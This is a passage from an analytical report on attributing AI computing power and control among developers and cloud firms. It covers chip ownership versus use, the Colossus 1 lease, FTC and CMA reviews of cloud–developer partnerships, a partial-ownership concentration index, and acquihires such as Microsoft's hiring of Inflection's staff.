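| Anthropic | very little | joint last | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 3 |

The brackets show 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results when a program draws the uncertain inputs at random many times (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The ownership figures for Google and Meta include chips still awaiting installation. xAI's ownership figure covers only running chips at its two main sites, and its use is higher than that figure because it also rented some chips. Epoch AI's documentation puts xAI's use at 635,000 rather than 615,000, but the difference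 is too small to affect its rank.

OpenAI rises from joint last to first and Anthropic from joint last to third, while all three laboratories with their own chips move down. OpenAI's first place is uncertain because its interval falls entirely within DeepMind's. Epoch AI is much more confident that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and thinks xAI was probably fifth.

The choice also changes how concentrated the industry looks. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if chips take one quarter to install and just over half if they take two. A regulator worried about who could withhold chips would start with the 71% ownership figure.

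These figures will soon be out of date. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic's spending has also risen steeply. Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026.

### Models running on a cloud company's chips

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Amazon has begun to do so too. Epoch AI excludes the chips they use for this from its figure of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI. In May, it estimated that including Microsoft's would add about 25%, with 50% as an upper bound. By September, it treated 25% as a high estimate. Adding 25% would bring OpenAI's total to almost 2.2 million.

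One argument for including hosted chips is that they do the same work as many of OpenAI's own chips, which run models for paying customers and which Epoch AI counts. Leaving hosted chips out also distorts the comparison with DeepMind, whose total includes the chips that run Gemini for Google Cloud's business customers. On Epoch AI's central figures, those chips come to about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Without them, DeepMind would have about 1 million, and OpenAI's lead would no longer look narrow.

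The argument against counting the hosted chips is that OpenAI doesn't control them, so it can't switch them to research when it wants to train a new model. The financial reason for counting them no longer applies either. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's hosted products, but it has received nothing since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026, even though the chips may still be running the same models for the same customers.

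An estimate of what OpenAI could train should therefore exclude the hosted chips. They belong in an estimate of how widely its models are used, provided the assessor treats Google's the same way. Epoch AI is considering a separate category for hosted chips, which would let readers make either comparison.

Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips on which cloud companies run Claude, books all the revenue from those customers as its own and pays the cloud companies a share. Epoch AI therefore includes the chips in Anthropic's total. It estimates their number from the revenue share, which was about $360 million for 2025. That implies hosted sales of roughly $1 billion, or between a fifth and a quarter of Anthropic's revenue from running models. But most of Anthropic's computing went to research and training, so the hosted chips made up only about 10% of the total.

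That share may have grown since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, when 48% of revenue came through the three big clouds. If sales through those clouds needed computing in proportion to revenue, they would account for up to 13% of the bill.

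OpenAI's figure thus excludes hosted use, while Anthropic's includes it. The published figures put OpenAI 46% ahead. Removing hosted use from Anthropic's figure raises the lead to about 60%, and adding Epoch AI's high estimate of hosted use to OpenAI's figure instead raises it to about 80%. OpenAI is ahead in all three cases, but anyone who quotes the ratio should say how they counted hosted chips.

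### Colossus 1 changes hands without changing owner

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its own model, Grok. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power. Epoch AI estimated its computing power at about 300,000 H100-equivalents in May and later revised this to 276,000, based on 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 newer ones.

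The lease did not change either company's total under the ownership rule, but under the use rule it moved 276,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic. Applying that shift to the December figures would raise Anthropic's total from 1.19 million to about 1.47 million and cut xAI's from 615,000 to about 340,000. Neither company's rank would change, but Anthropic would have more than four times as much computing power as xAI instead of about twice as much.

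xAI's laboratory did not in fact shrink that far, because its newer site, Colossus 2, was growing. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, leaving xAI about 1.1 million after Colossus 1, or somewhat less if Anthropic was already using part of Colossus 2. Then Google agreed to rent another 280,000 or so from October. The largest owner of AI chips in the world is now a tenant as well as a landlord.

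Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and xAI, said he was willing to lease Colossus 1 because training had already moved to Colossus 2. Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026) cites a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that the site had mismatched chips and delays in its connection to SpaceX's other data centres. If that is right, the site was less useful for Grok than its chip count suggests, and Anthropic gained more capability than xAI gave up. H100-equivalents don't capture this difference because they measure a chip's peak arithmetic performance, however badly it is connected.

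The deal soon grew to cover part of Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. SpaceX's June prospectus describes about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, roughly 95,000 more than Colossus 1 contains. If the extra chips are Blackwells, like the rest of Colossus 2, they add about 240,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the total to just over 500,000.

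At that size, the deal shows that estimates based on spending can overstate computing power. An analyst who knew only that Anthropic was paying $15 billion a year and assumed a price of $2 per H100-equivalent hour would have estimated that it had more than 850,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

### What a lease is worth in a crisis

A tenant has the right to use the machines, but the landlord keeps control of the building, the power supply and the network connections. If a dispute broke out during a training run, the landlord's staff could stop the run the same day, whether or not the contract allowed it. A court might later award Anthropic damages, but the company would still have lost weeks of training time.

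Musk claims that SpaceX has the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", but the formal announcement contained no such clause (Fortune, 2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX could use such a power to shut down a dangerous agent or to weaken a competitor, and an outsider might not be able to tell which it was doing.

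The ordinary exit terms are better documented. In May, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026) reports his explanation that SpaceX might need the capacity itself and would then give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers wrote to the US securities regulator in June that if the agreements ended, other customers would readily take the capacity, or SpaceX could use it for its own models.

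Anthropic has since secured its computing capacity for somewhat longer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that by October it had agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but neither can give that notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. SpaceX could therefore take back the first block of chips by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

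Ninety days is a short time to replace computing capacity. Anthropic's filing refers to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of what it has ordered does not exist yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that one side can terminate. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX gave notice in January, most of this capacity would arrive too late to replace what Anthropic lost.

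Anthropic's other contracts last longer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) cites a Wall Street Journal count of about $450 billion in cloud agreements over seven to ten years, most of it non-cancellable. Besides the $110 billion for Amazon, Anthropic owes Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the machines. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cloud commitments at $475 billion or more, and at up to $750 billion with chip leases included. These commitments to pay do not guarantee supply. They protect the providers first, and they protect Anthropic mainly because a provider that stopped delivering would risk losing the income.

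SpaceX has the same incentive. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX probably wouldn't cut off a customer that large, especially from a facility poorly suited to its own work. The incentive would weaken if Grok's success made the chips more valuable to SpaceX than the rent, or if another customer offered the same price. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find such a customer.

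Some companies that rent out chips also develop their own models, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. They have a further reason to take chips back, since doing so strengthens their own laboratory and weakens a rival. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out computing, would gain from taking chips back only if another customer paid more. Anthropic spreads the risk by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but it can't immediately replace one supplier's chips with another's spare capacity if the software needs adapting first.

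A forecast of what Anthropic can train in the second half of 2027 should list the chips it rents from SpaceX separately, along with the earliest date SpaceX could take them back.

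## Partnerships and minority stakes

Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, sell access to its models and own part of it. Microsoft has been both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it since 2019. Companies tied together this closely are one actor if the investor can decide what the developer does, because then there is only one set of decisions to assess. An investor that only shares in the profit wants the developer to do well but can't give it orders. Many partnerships fall between these two cases, and the contracts that would show how much control the investor has are confidential, though competition authorities in the United States and Britain have read some of them.

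### What the FTC found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even if it has no enforcement case against them. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, asking for contracts, side letters, details of regular meetings and the analyses their senior managers had used. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

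These documents are better evidence than press releases because the companies wrote most of them for their own use. Their main weakness is that staff had to protect trade secrets, so staff often write that "at least one" partnership includes some right without saying which partnership. A reader therefore can't add up the rights to work out how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI.

All three partnerships gave the cloud company a financial interest in the developer. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's and Google's shares reportedly carried no voting rights. Microsoft had a right to a share of OpenAI's profit, reportedly up to a cap of $92 billion. The partners also shared revenue, and buying the developer outright appeared as a possibility in some of the cloud companies'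 internal documents.

The rights to influence decisions varied more. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent until July 2024. One person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

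Some contracts also limited what the developer could do with its own products. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud, and it could not reserve a substantially better model for its direct customers. Such terms don't restrict research, but they give the investor some control over when and how the developer sells the results.

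Information also flowed to the investors. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to use its access to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. FTC staff also describe an exchange of employees, in which engineers from one company worked on the other's teams. This kind of access can make the investor more capable, but none of the four attribution rules covers it.

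Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed in November 2023 that Microsoft could carry on OpenAI's work if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data. He said this during a crisis at OpenAI, when he had customers to reassure, so he may have exaggerated. But if he was even partly right, an assessment of Microsoft's capability at the time should have included OpenAI's existing technology, whether or not Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

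### Money that comes back

The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic committed early on to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. FTC staff call this "circular spending" and suggest it may have reduced how much the cloud companies stood to lose.

Suppose Northgate invests $4 billion in Larch, and Larch agrees to spend all of it on Northgate's data centres. If supplying the computing costs Northgate $2.4 billion, it has paid that much for shares priced at $4 billion. If Larch fails, Northgate still has the chips and can rent them to someone else. A real cloud company made the same point about its partner in an internal document.

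The internal documents suggest that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one company said publicly that different teams had negotiated them. One of the several listed the cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Assessors risk double counting because the same $4 billion appears as Larch's funding and later as Northgate's revenue. Adding the two overstates how much outside money has entered the industry.

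### What the FTC staff did not decide

The staff listed three "areas to watch": whether the partnerships would leave other developers short of chips and engineers, whether they would make it costly for a developer to switch cloud providers, and whether they gave the cloud companies information that competitors lacked. The staff did not say whether any company had broken the law, define a market, or determine whether the partnerships had harmed competition. That would have required evidence from rivals and customers, and the study covered only the partners.

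Two commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to that list. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. He pointed to the staff's hedging and advised readers to skip the section or treat it with great scepticism. But he thought AI might be the biggest challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, and he wanted the FTC to make sure that those companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken that challenge. He also feared that hasty regulation would stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

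Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined his objection. She found the account of the contracts valuable and said it left no doubt that cloud companies play a significant role in shaping AI products. She also suggested further study of whether contracts between cloud companies and developers might contain terms that lead to restrictions on what consumers can say. This suggestion is useful because a supplier can shape a product through its terms of service without owning shares in the developer.

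Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, drew a firmer conclusion from the same evidence. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Raises Antitrust Concerns Over Big Tech’s AI Partnerships*, she said it showed how such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The documents show that this could happen. Ferguson is right that they don't show how often it did, but his criticism doesn't affect the description of the contracts.

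### Three levels of control in UK law

British merger law comes closer to asking when two companies count as one. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if two businesses "cease to be distinct", which means that they come under common ownership or control. Control has three levels:

- Material influence is the ability to affect the other company's policy in a significant way.
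- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice.
- A controlling interest is outright legal control, normally through a majority of the votes.

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. Suppose Northgate acquires 26% of the votes in Larch, a British company. Northgate can then block a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast, so it probably has material influence. If it holds 45%, and the shareholders who attend meetings usually hold 80% of the votes in total, Northgate will win any ordinary vote, which looks like de facto control. At 51% it has a controlling interest.

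When the CMA assesses an investor's influence, it considers board seats, supply contracts, loans and the investor's expertise as well as votes. It reviews the relationship as a whole, and there is no fixed line between material influence and de facto control. A move up from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

Besides finding control, the CMA must find that the target has a large enough turnover in the UK, or that the two companies together account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service there. A four-month time limit also applies to completed deals, normally running from when the deal happened or became public. The CMA decides whether a deal harms competition only if the deal passes all these tests.

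### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, but OpenAI announced his return four days after the dismissal. In December, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority began investigating whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. It published its conclusions in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

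Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA had not investigated the original deal because OpenAI sold nothing in the UK at the time, and it was now too late to review it. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

The evidence for control was substantial. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and for years its only supplier of computing power. It had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, excluding artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most work. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its position over five "critical inputs". The CMA found that Microsoft had used its role as funder and supplier to put pressure on OpenAI. In early 2023, for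 example, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

The events of November 2023 were weaker evidence of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI than they had seemed. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the board afterwards. Microsoft's job offers helped Altman, who might not have returned without them, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Microsoft heard about the proposed new board through Altman and did not have the final say on it.

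OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by finding other investors and sources of computing power. In January 2025, during the investigation, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity. OpenAI could now get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it, and could build more of its own for research and training. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. In March the CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's policy.

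The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* reports that the campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed the CMA had been "defanged", and linked it to government pressure on regulators to promote growth. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because the published decision omits the most telling examples of Microsoft's influence. The CMA gave weight to a change that was only six weeks old, and it might have found the case harder in 2024, so an assessor would be wrong to treat its answer as permanent.

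The phrase "cease to be distinct" can also mislead, because material influence is enough to meet the definition. Under UK merger law, Microsoft and OpenAI had probably ceased to be distinct in 2019. This low threshold lets the CMA review deals early, but it is a poor reason to treat every decision OpenAI has made since then as Microsoft's.

### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, because Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, and was not Anthropic's only source of chips, customers or money. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon and sold its models through several channels.

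Google had a right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such a right could help an investor influence a company, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. The CMA also read the companies' internal documents and found frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

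That reasoning is persuasive as long as the investors disagree. If Amazon and Google both wanted Anthropic to delay a product, their advice would carry more weight than either company's alone, and an analyst who examined each partnership separately could miss that combined influence. The evidence can also be hard to get. Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. An outside analyst would have had little chance of finding it.

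Amazon's case ended differently, without a CMA decision on whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. UKTN's *CMA says Amazon’s Anthropic deal does not merit further investigation* (2024) lists Amazon's rights, which included consulting and advising Anthropic and being the first to hear of a change of control. Amazon was also Anthropic's main cloud provider for certain kinds of work. Competition Intelligence (2024) notes that the CMA considered that rights like these could contribute to material influence. The CMA had no power to go further because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not reach a 25% share of supply.

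Only the Google decision supports the claim that Anthropic's investors don't influence it, though people sometimes cite both Anthropic decisions as proof. The Amazon decision depended on the size of Anthropic's British sales, not on who makes the company's decisions.

Critics had argued that the companies designed their partnerships to get past such tests. ARTICLE 19's *AI Partnership CSO Submission To CMA* (2024) describes the deals as different legal forms of one strategy to bring start-ups under the large companies' control before they become serious competitors. That may well be part of the motive for accepting shares without votes, but an investor that gives up votes to avoid an investigation still can't use them in the next dispute. The suspicion is more useful as a reason to look for influence elsewhere, especially in supply contracts and side letters.

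### Who owns what in late 2026

The stakes have changed a great deal since these investigations.

| Investor | Developer | Stake | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about 27% | October 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7% | November 2026 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | investment of up to $10 billion | announced November 2025 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | investment of up to $5 billion | announced November 2025 |

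Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI dates from OpenAI's restructuring, when Microsoft's capped right to profit became an ordinary shareholding. The stake has probably shrunk since then, because OpenAI has raised more money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% in the restructuring. It controls the company despite holding less than Microsoft, because it appoints the board.

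When Microsoft and Nvidia announced their investments in Anthropic, Anthropic also promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. At the valuation reported at the time, about $350 billion, Microsoft's investment would have bought at most 1.4% of the company and Nvidia's at most 2.9%. Microsoft thus has a large stake in OpenAI and a small one in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is no longer mostly exclusive. In the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts first, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies renegotiated in April 2026, and Amazon now runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which the old API exclusivity would have ruled out. Microsoft therefore has a stronger case than it did in March 2025 that it does not control OpenAI, even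 though OpenAI is still committed to giving it a great deal of business.

### Is the industry a single company?

Wired has published the claim that the AI industry now amounts to a single company. The claim has some merit, because the same few firms invest in, supply, buy from and distribute for one another, and money invested in a developer comes back as cloud revenue. If customers stopped paying for AI, the losses would spread quickly from developers to the companies that own their shares and lease them chips. For estimating the risk of a financial crash, treating these firms as one company may be a better approximation than treating them as independent.

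Treating an AI developer and its investor as one company is a bad description of how they make decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive without consulting Microsoft, its largest investor. Three months earlier, OpenAI had announced a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's customers, and in 2024 it made ChatGPT work with Google's file storage as well as Microsoft's. In a document included in the FTC study, a cloud company remarked that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Another respondent worried that cloud companies might clone their partners' research.

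The restrictive clauses in the contracts are also evidence of rivalry. A cloud company that could tell a developer when to release its models would not need to negotiate for equal treatment. Partners may still compete less than unrelated companies do, because an investor that takes customers from a company it partly owns reduces the value of its own stake. How much less depends on the size of the stake and on who makes the decisions, and economists have a way to quantify both.

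### Measuring a stake of 30%

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally between two firms scores 50² + 50² = 5,000.

The HHI treats firms as completely separate or completely merged. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, use a modified index that allows for stakes in between. It goes through every pair of firms, including each firm paired with itself, multiplies their market shares and gives the result a weight:

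MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖ sⱼ sₖ

Here sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of firms j and k. The weight wⱼₖ is how much the people who control firm j care about a dollar of profit at firm k, compared with a dollar at firm j. It depends on each owner i's control over firm j, written γᵢⱼ, and share of firm k's profit, written βᵢₖ.

wⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ ÷ Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ

A firm paired with itself always has a weight of 1, and these pairs alone give the ordinary HHI. If no owner has interests in two firms, all the other weights are zero and the two indexes are equal.

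Ash and Birch are two fictional firms, each with half the market. Ash has a single owner. Ash buys a silent 30% stake in Birch, which gives it 30% of the profit but no say in how Birch is run. Birch's founders keep the other 70% and all the control.

When Ash raises its price, some of its customers leave for Birch, and Ash now gets back 30 cents of every extra dollar Birch earns. Ash therefore gives Birch's profit a weight of 0.3 in its decisions, which adds 0.3 × 50 × 50 = 750 points to the index. Birch's founders own nothing in Ash, so their decisions add nothing. The total is 5,750. If the firms merged completely, both weights would be 1, and the index would be 5,000 + 2,500 + 2,500 = 10,000.

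Suppose that Ash still owns 30% of Birch but controls it completely. Ash's own decisions add 750 points, as before. Ash now also makes Birch's decisions, and it receives 30 cents of each dollar of Birch's profit and all of its own. In Birch's decisions, the weight on Ash's profit is therefore 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.33, which adds 3.33 × 2,500 = 8,333 points. The total is about 14,083, higher than for a monopoly.

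The arithmetic reflects a real conflict of interest. Ash's owner would give up $3 of profit at Birch to gain $1 at Ash, because the owner bears only 90 cents of the loss. After a full merger, the same trade would lose the owner $2. Ash therefore has a stronger reason to hold Birch back when it controls Birch through a small stake than when it owns Birch outright, and that reason gets stronger as the stake shrinks.

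| Ash's stake in Birch | Silent | With total control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,250 | 30,250 |
| 30% | 5,750 | 14,083 |
| 50% | 6,250 | 11,250 |

A score above 10,000 doesn't mean that a market is worse than a monopoly in every respect, because the index holds market shares fixed, whereas an owner with such incentives would change them. If the two firms sold the same product at the same cost, Ash would probably close Birch and serve its customers itself, leaving an ordinary monopoly. Birch's other shareholders could also sue under company law if Ash ran Birch at their expense. If the courts forced Ash to run Birch purely in Birch's interest, the score would return to 5,750.

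The same calculation can test the claim about a single company. In a hypothetical market split equally among Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, the index is 2,500 without any stakes. Counting Google's 13.7% of Anthropic and Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI as silent stakes adds 86 and 169 points, for a total of about 2,755. A single company would score 10,000. If Microsoft's stake instead gave it complete control of OpenAI, the total would be about 5,070. In this example, control of OpenAI affects the index far more than a few percentage points of its shares, and Microsoft's actual position is somewhere between silent and controlling.

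An attribution rule that gives Microsoft "27% of OpenAI" treats these cases the same. An assessor needs one figure for Microsoft's share of the profit and a separate judgement about which of OpenAI's decisions Microsoft can make or block.

Even the modified index works only if someone in control wants profit. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board and has no financial interest in the company. If the trust had all the control, the formula would divide zero by zero. The trustees might slow Anthropic down for safety or speed it up to stay ahead of a less careful rival, and their shareholding would not help predict which.

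## Acquisitions, hiring and licences

Unlike an investor that buys a few shares, a company that buys a whole developer, or hires most of its staff, takes over resources such as engineers and chips. After such a deal, it is usually clear who directs which resources, but growth figures are harder to interpret because a company can double in size without building anything.

A capability assessment should count bought resources in full as soon as the company can use them, because engineers who arrived last month can train a dangerous model as well as engineers who have been there for years. An estimate of how fast the company improves through its own work should exclude the purchase. An analyst who confuses the two measures may mistake one large purchase for a faster pace of research and project that pace into the future.

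### Growth with and without a purchase

Suppose the fictional developer Sorrel has 100 units of computing power in January and its rival Alder has 120. Sorrel buys Alder during the year, and by December the combined company has 300 units. Sorrel's headline growth is 300 ÷ 100, or 3 times. Like-for-like growth includes Alder's chips in the starting figure:

300 ÷ (100 + 120) = 1.36

The combined company has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4. The headline figure correctly measures how much more computing power Sorrel's managers can use than in January, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. Another year of threefold growth would take Sorrel to 900 units, while growth at the like-for-like rate would take it to only about 410. To reach 900 at that rate, Sorrel would have to start the year by buying rivals with another 360 units between them.

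An analyst might instead subtract Alder's 120 units from the final figure, which gives 180 ÷ 100, or 1.8 times. This method counts all 80 units added during the year as Sorrel's, even if Alder's managers had ordered half of them before the sale. The result is a fair measure of the original company only if Alder's own stock stayed at 120, which outsiders can rarely check once the companies have merged their data centres.

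The starting figures should also be from the same date. If Alder had 60 units in January and reached 120 just before the sale, the correct starting total is 160, and like-for-like growth is about 1.9 times. Some of that growth happened under Alder's old managers, so an assessor who wants to judge Sorrel's management of Alder should start the comparison on the day of the sale.

Sorrel also paid for the 80 additional units, so "own work" can include growth that a company paid for. Like-for-like growth includes new chips because no one was using them before. Renting a working data centre is more like buying Alder. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 increased its computing power without adding to the world's, so a like-for-like figure for Anthropic should include that site at both the start and the end of the period.

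In a concentration assessment, the purchase counts in full, because in January the two companies could still have competed with each other. If the world had 1,000 units in January and 1,200 in December, Sorrel's share rose from 10% to 25%, while the two companies' combined share rose only from 22% to 25%.

### Whether a purchase belongs to the buyer

The argument for crediting a company with what it buys is that it chose the target, paid for it and now directs it. A rule that excluded everything a company pays for would leave little to assess, because companies get most of their resources that way. They recruit engineers trained by universities and other firms, and most buy chips that someone else designed.

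Choosing well also takes skill, and there is some evidence that companies that know more about AI buy more AI firms. *When AI Know-How Becomes a Growth Option*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises a study of public companies in the United States from 2004 to 2015. Companies with a higher share of AI patents in their portfolios were more likely to acquire AI firms. They tended to pick targets that spent less on research relative to sales, regularly turned ideas into products, and sold similar things or had similar customers. Companies with little AI experience bought AI firms less often, and tended to choose ones with more research and fewer finished products.

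The researchers think uncertainty explains this, since a buyer that understands the technology can better judge what it is getting. But the study shows only an association, and ambitious managers might cause both the patents and the purchases. The study period also ends years before the current boom, in which buyers have often wanted researchers more than finished products. If the pattern still holds, headline growth will make the most capable AI companies in particular look better than they are, because they buy the most.

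The argument against crediting the buyer is that the capability already existed and only its owner changed. Alder's chips were training models in January and would have continued to do so without Sorrel. Growth through acquisition is also limited by the number of rivals Sorrel can buy.

A team that leaves soon after its firm is acquired is a hard case for both arguments. Suppose Sorrel's research output is 100 and it buys a small firm whose engineers add 20. They all resign within a year, but output falls from 120 to only 108 because Sorrel's other engineers have learned their methods.

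| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| What Sorrel can do after the resignations | 108 |
| Headline growth | 108 ÷ 100 = 1.08 |
| Like-for-like growth | 108 ÷ 120 = 0.90 |

Sorrel's claim to the engineers as their buyer is weak, because it could direct them only while they chose to stay. However, the extra 8 units came from what people learned at Sorrel, so they count as Sorrel's own growth rather than a transfer of existing capability. The like-for-like figure obscures this gain because it also includes the loss of the team. The figure is a good measure of how the purchase turned out but a poor measure of the rest of Sorrel's research, so an assessor should record the team's arrival and departure separately.

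### Microsoft and Inflection

A company can also take over another company's staff without buying that company, in a deal known as an acquihire. In March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired people from Inflection, a start-up that developed language models and a chatbot called Pi. The hires made up almost the entire team and included two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.

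The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the agreements that went with the job offers. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could still license it to others. It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed to lend back some of the former staff for technical support.

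The CMA's test is whether enterprises "cease to be distinct". In British law, an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, so it didn't matter that Inflection survived as a legal person. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired part of a working business or only "bare assets", such as equipment and employees. Under a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, this depends on whether the buyer got more than it could have got by acquiring the assets separately on the market, and whether the extra benefit came from the assets having been used together before.

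Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people. Each person it hired had resigned from Inflection and accepted an individual offer, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and some Inflection employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. The licence only protected the new employees from lawsuits over what they already knew. Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and the new employees were working on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

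The CMA considered that, despite the separate employment contracts, the economic reality was that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which could move to Microsoft's products immediately. The team carried on at least part of Inflection's work on consumer products. AI technology goes out of date quickly unless people keep developing it, so the CMA considered the development team to be "at the core" of such a business. It held that the team and its know-how would have been enough to make this a merger, even without the licence. The waiver of legal claims was a precondition for the job offers, which makes it unlikely that the employees resigned independently of one another.

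The Supreme Court drew its distinction to keep merger control from applying to companies that acquire inputs to grow organically. An assessor can use it to decide what belongs in the starting figure for like-for-like growth. If Sorrel recruits 50 engineers from 30 employers and trains them to work together, the resulting team counts as its own growth. If it instead hires 50 engineers who already work together, it has acquired most of what they can do in their first week.

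The CMA nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024, because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had at most 5% of UK visits to the chatbot websites in the data, and rivals could easily copy Pi's features if customers came to value them. A deal can therefore transfer a real rival's business without harming competition or adding much to the buyer's market share.

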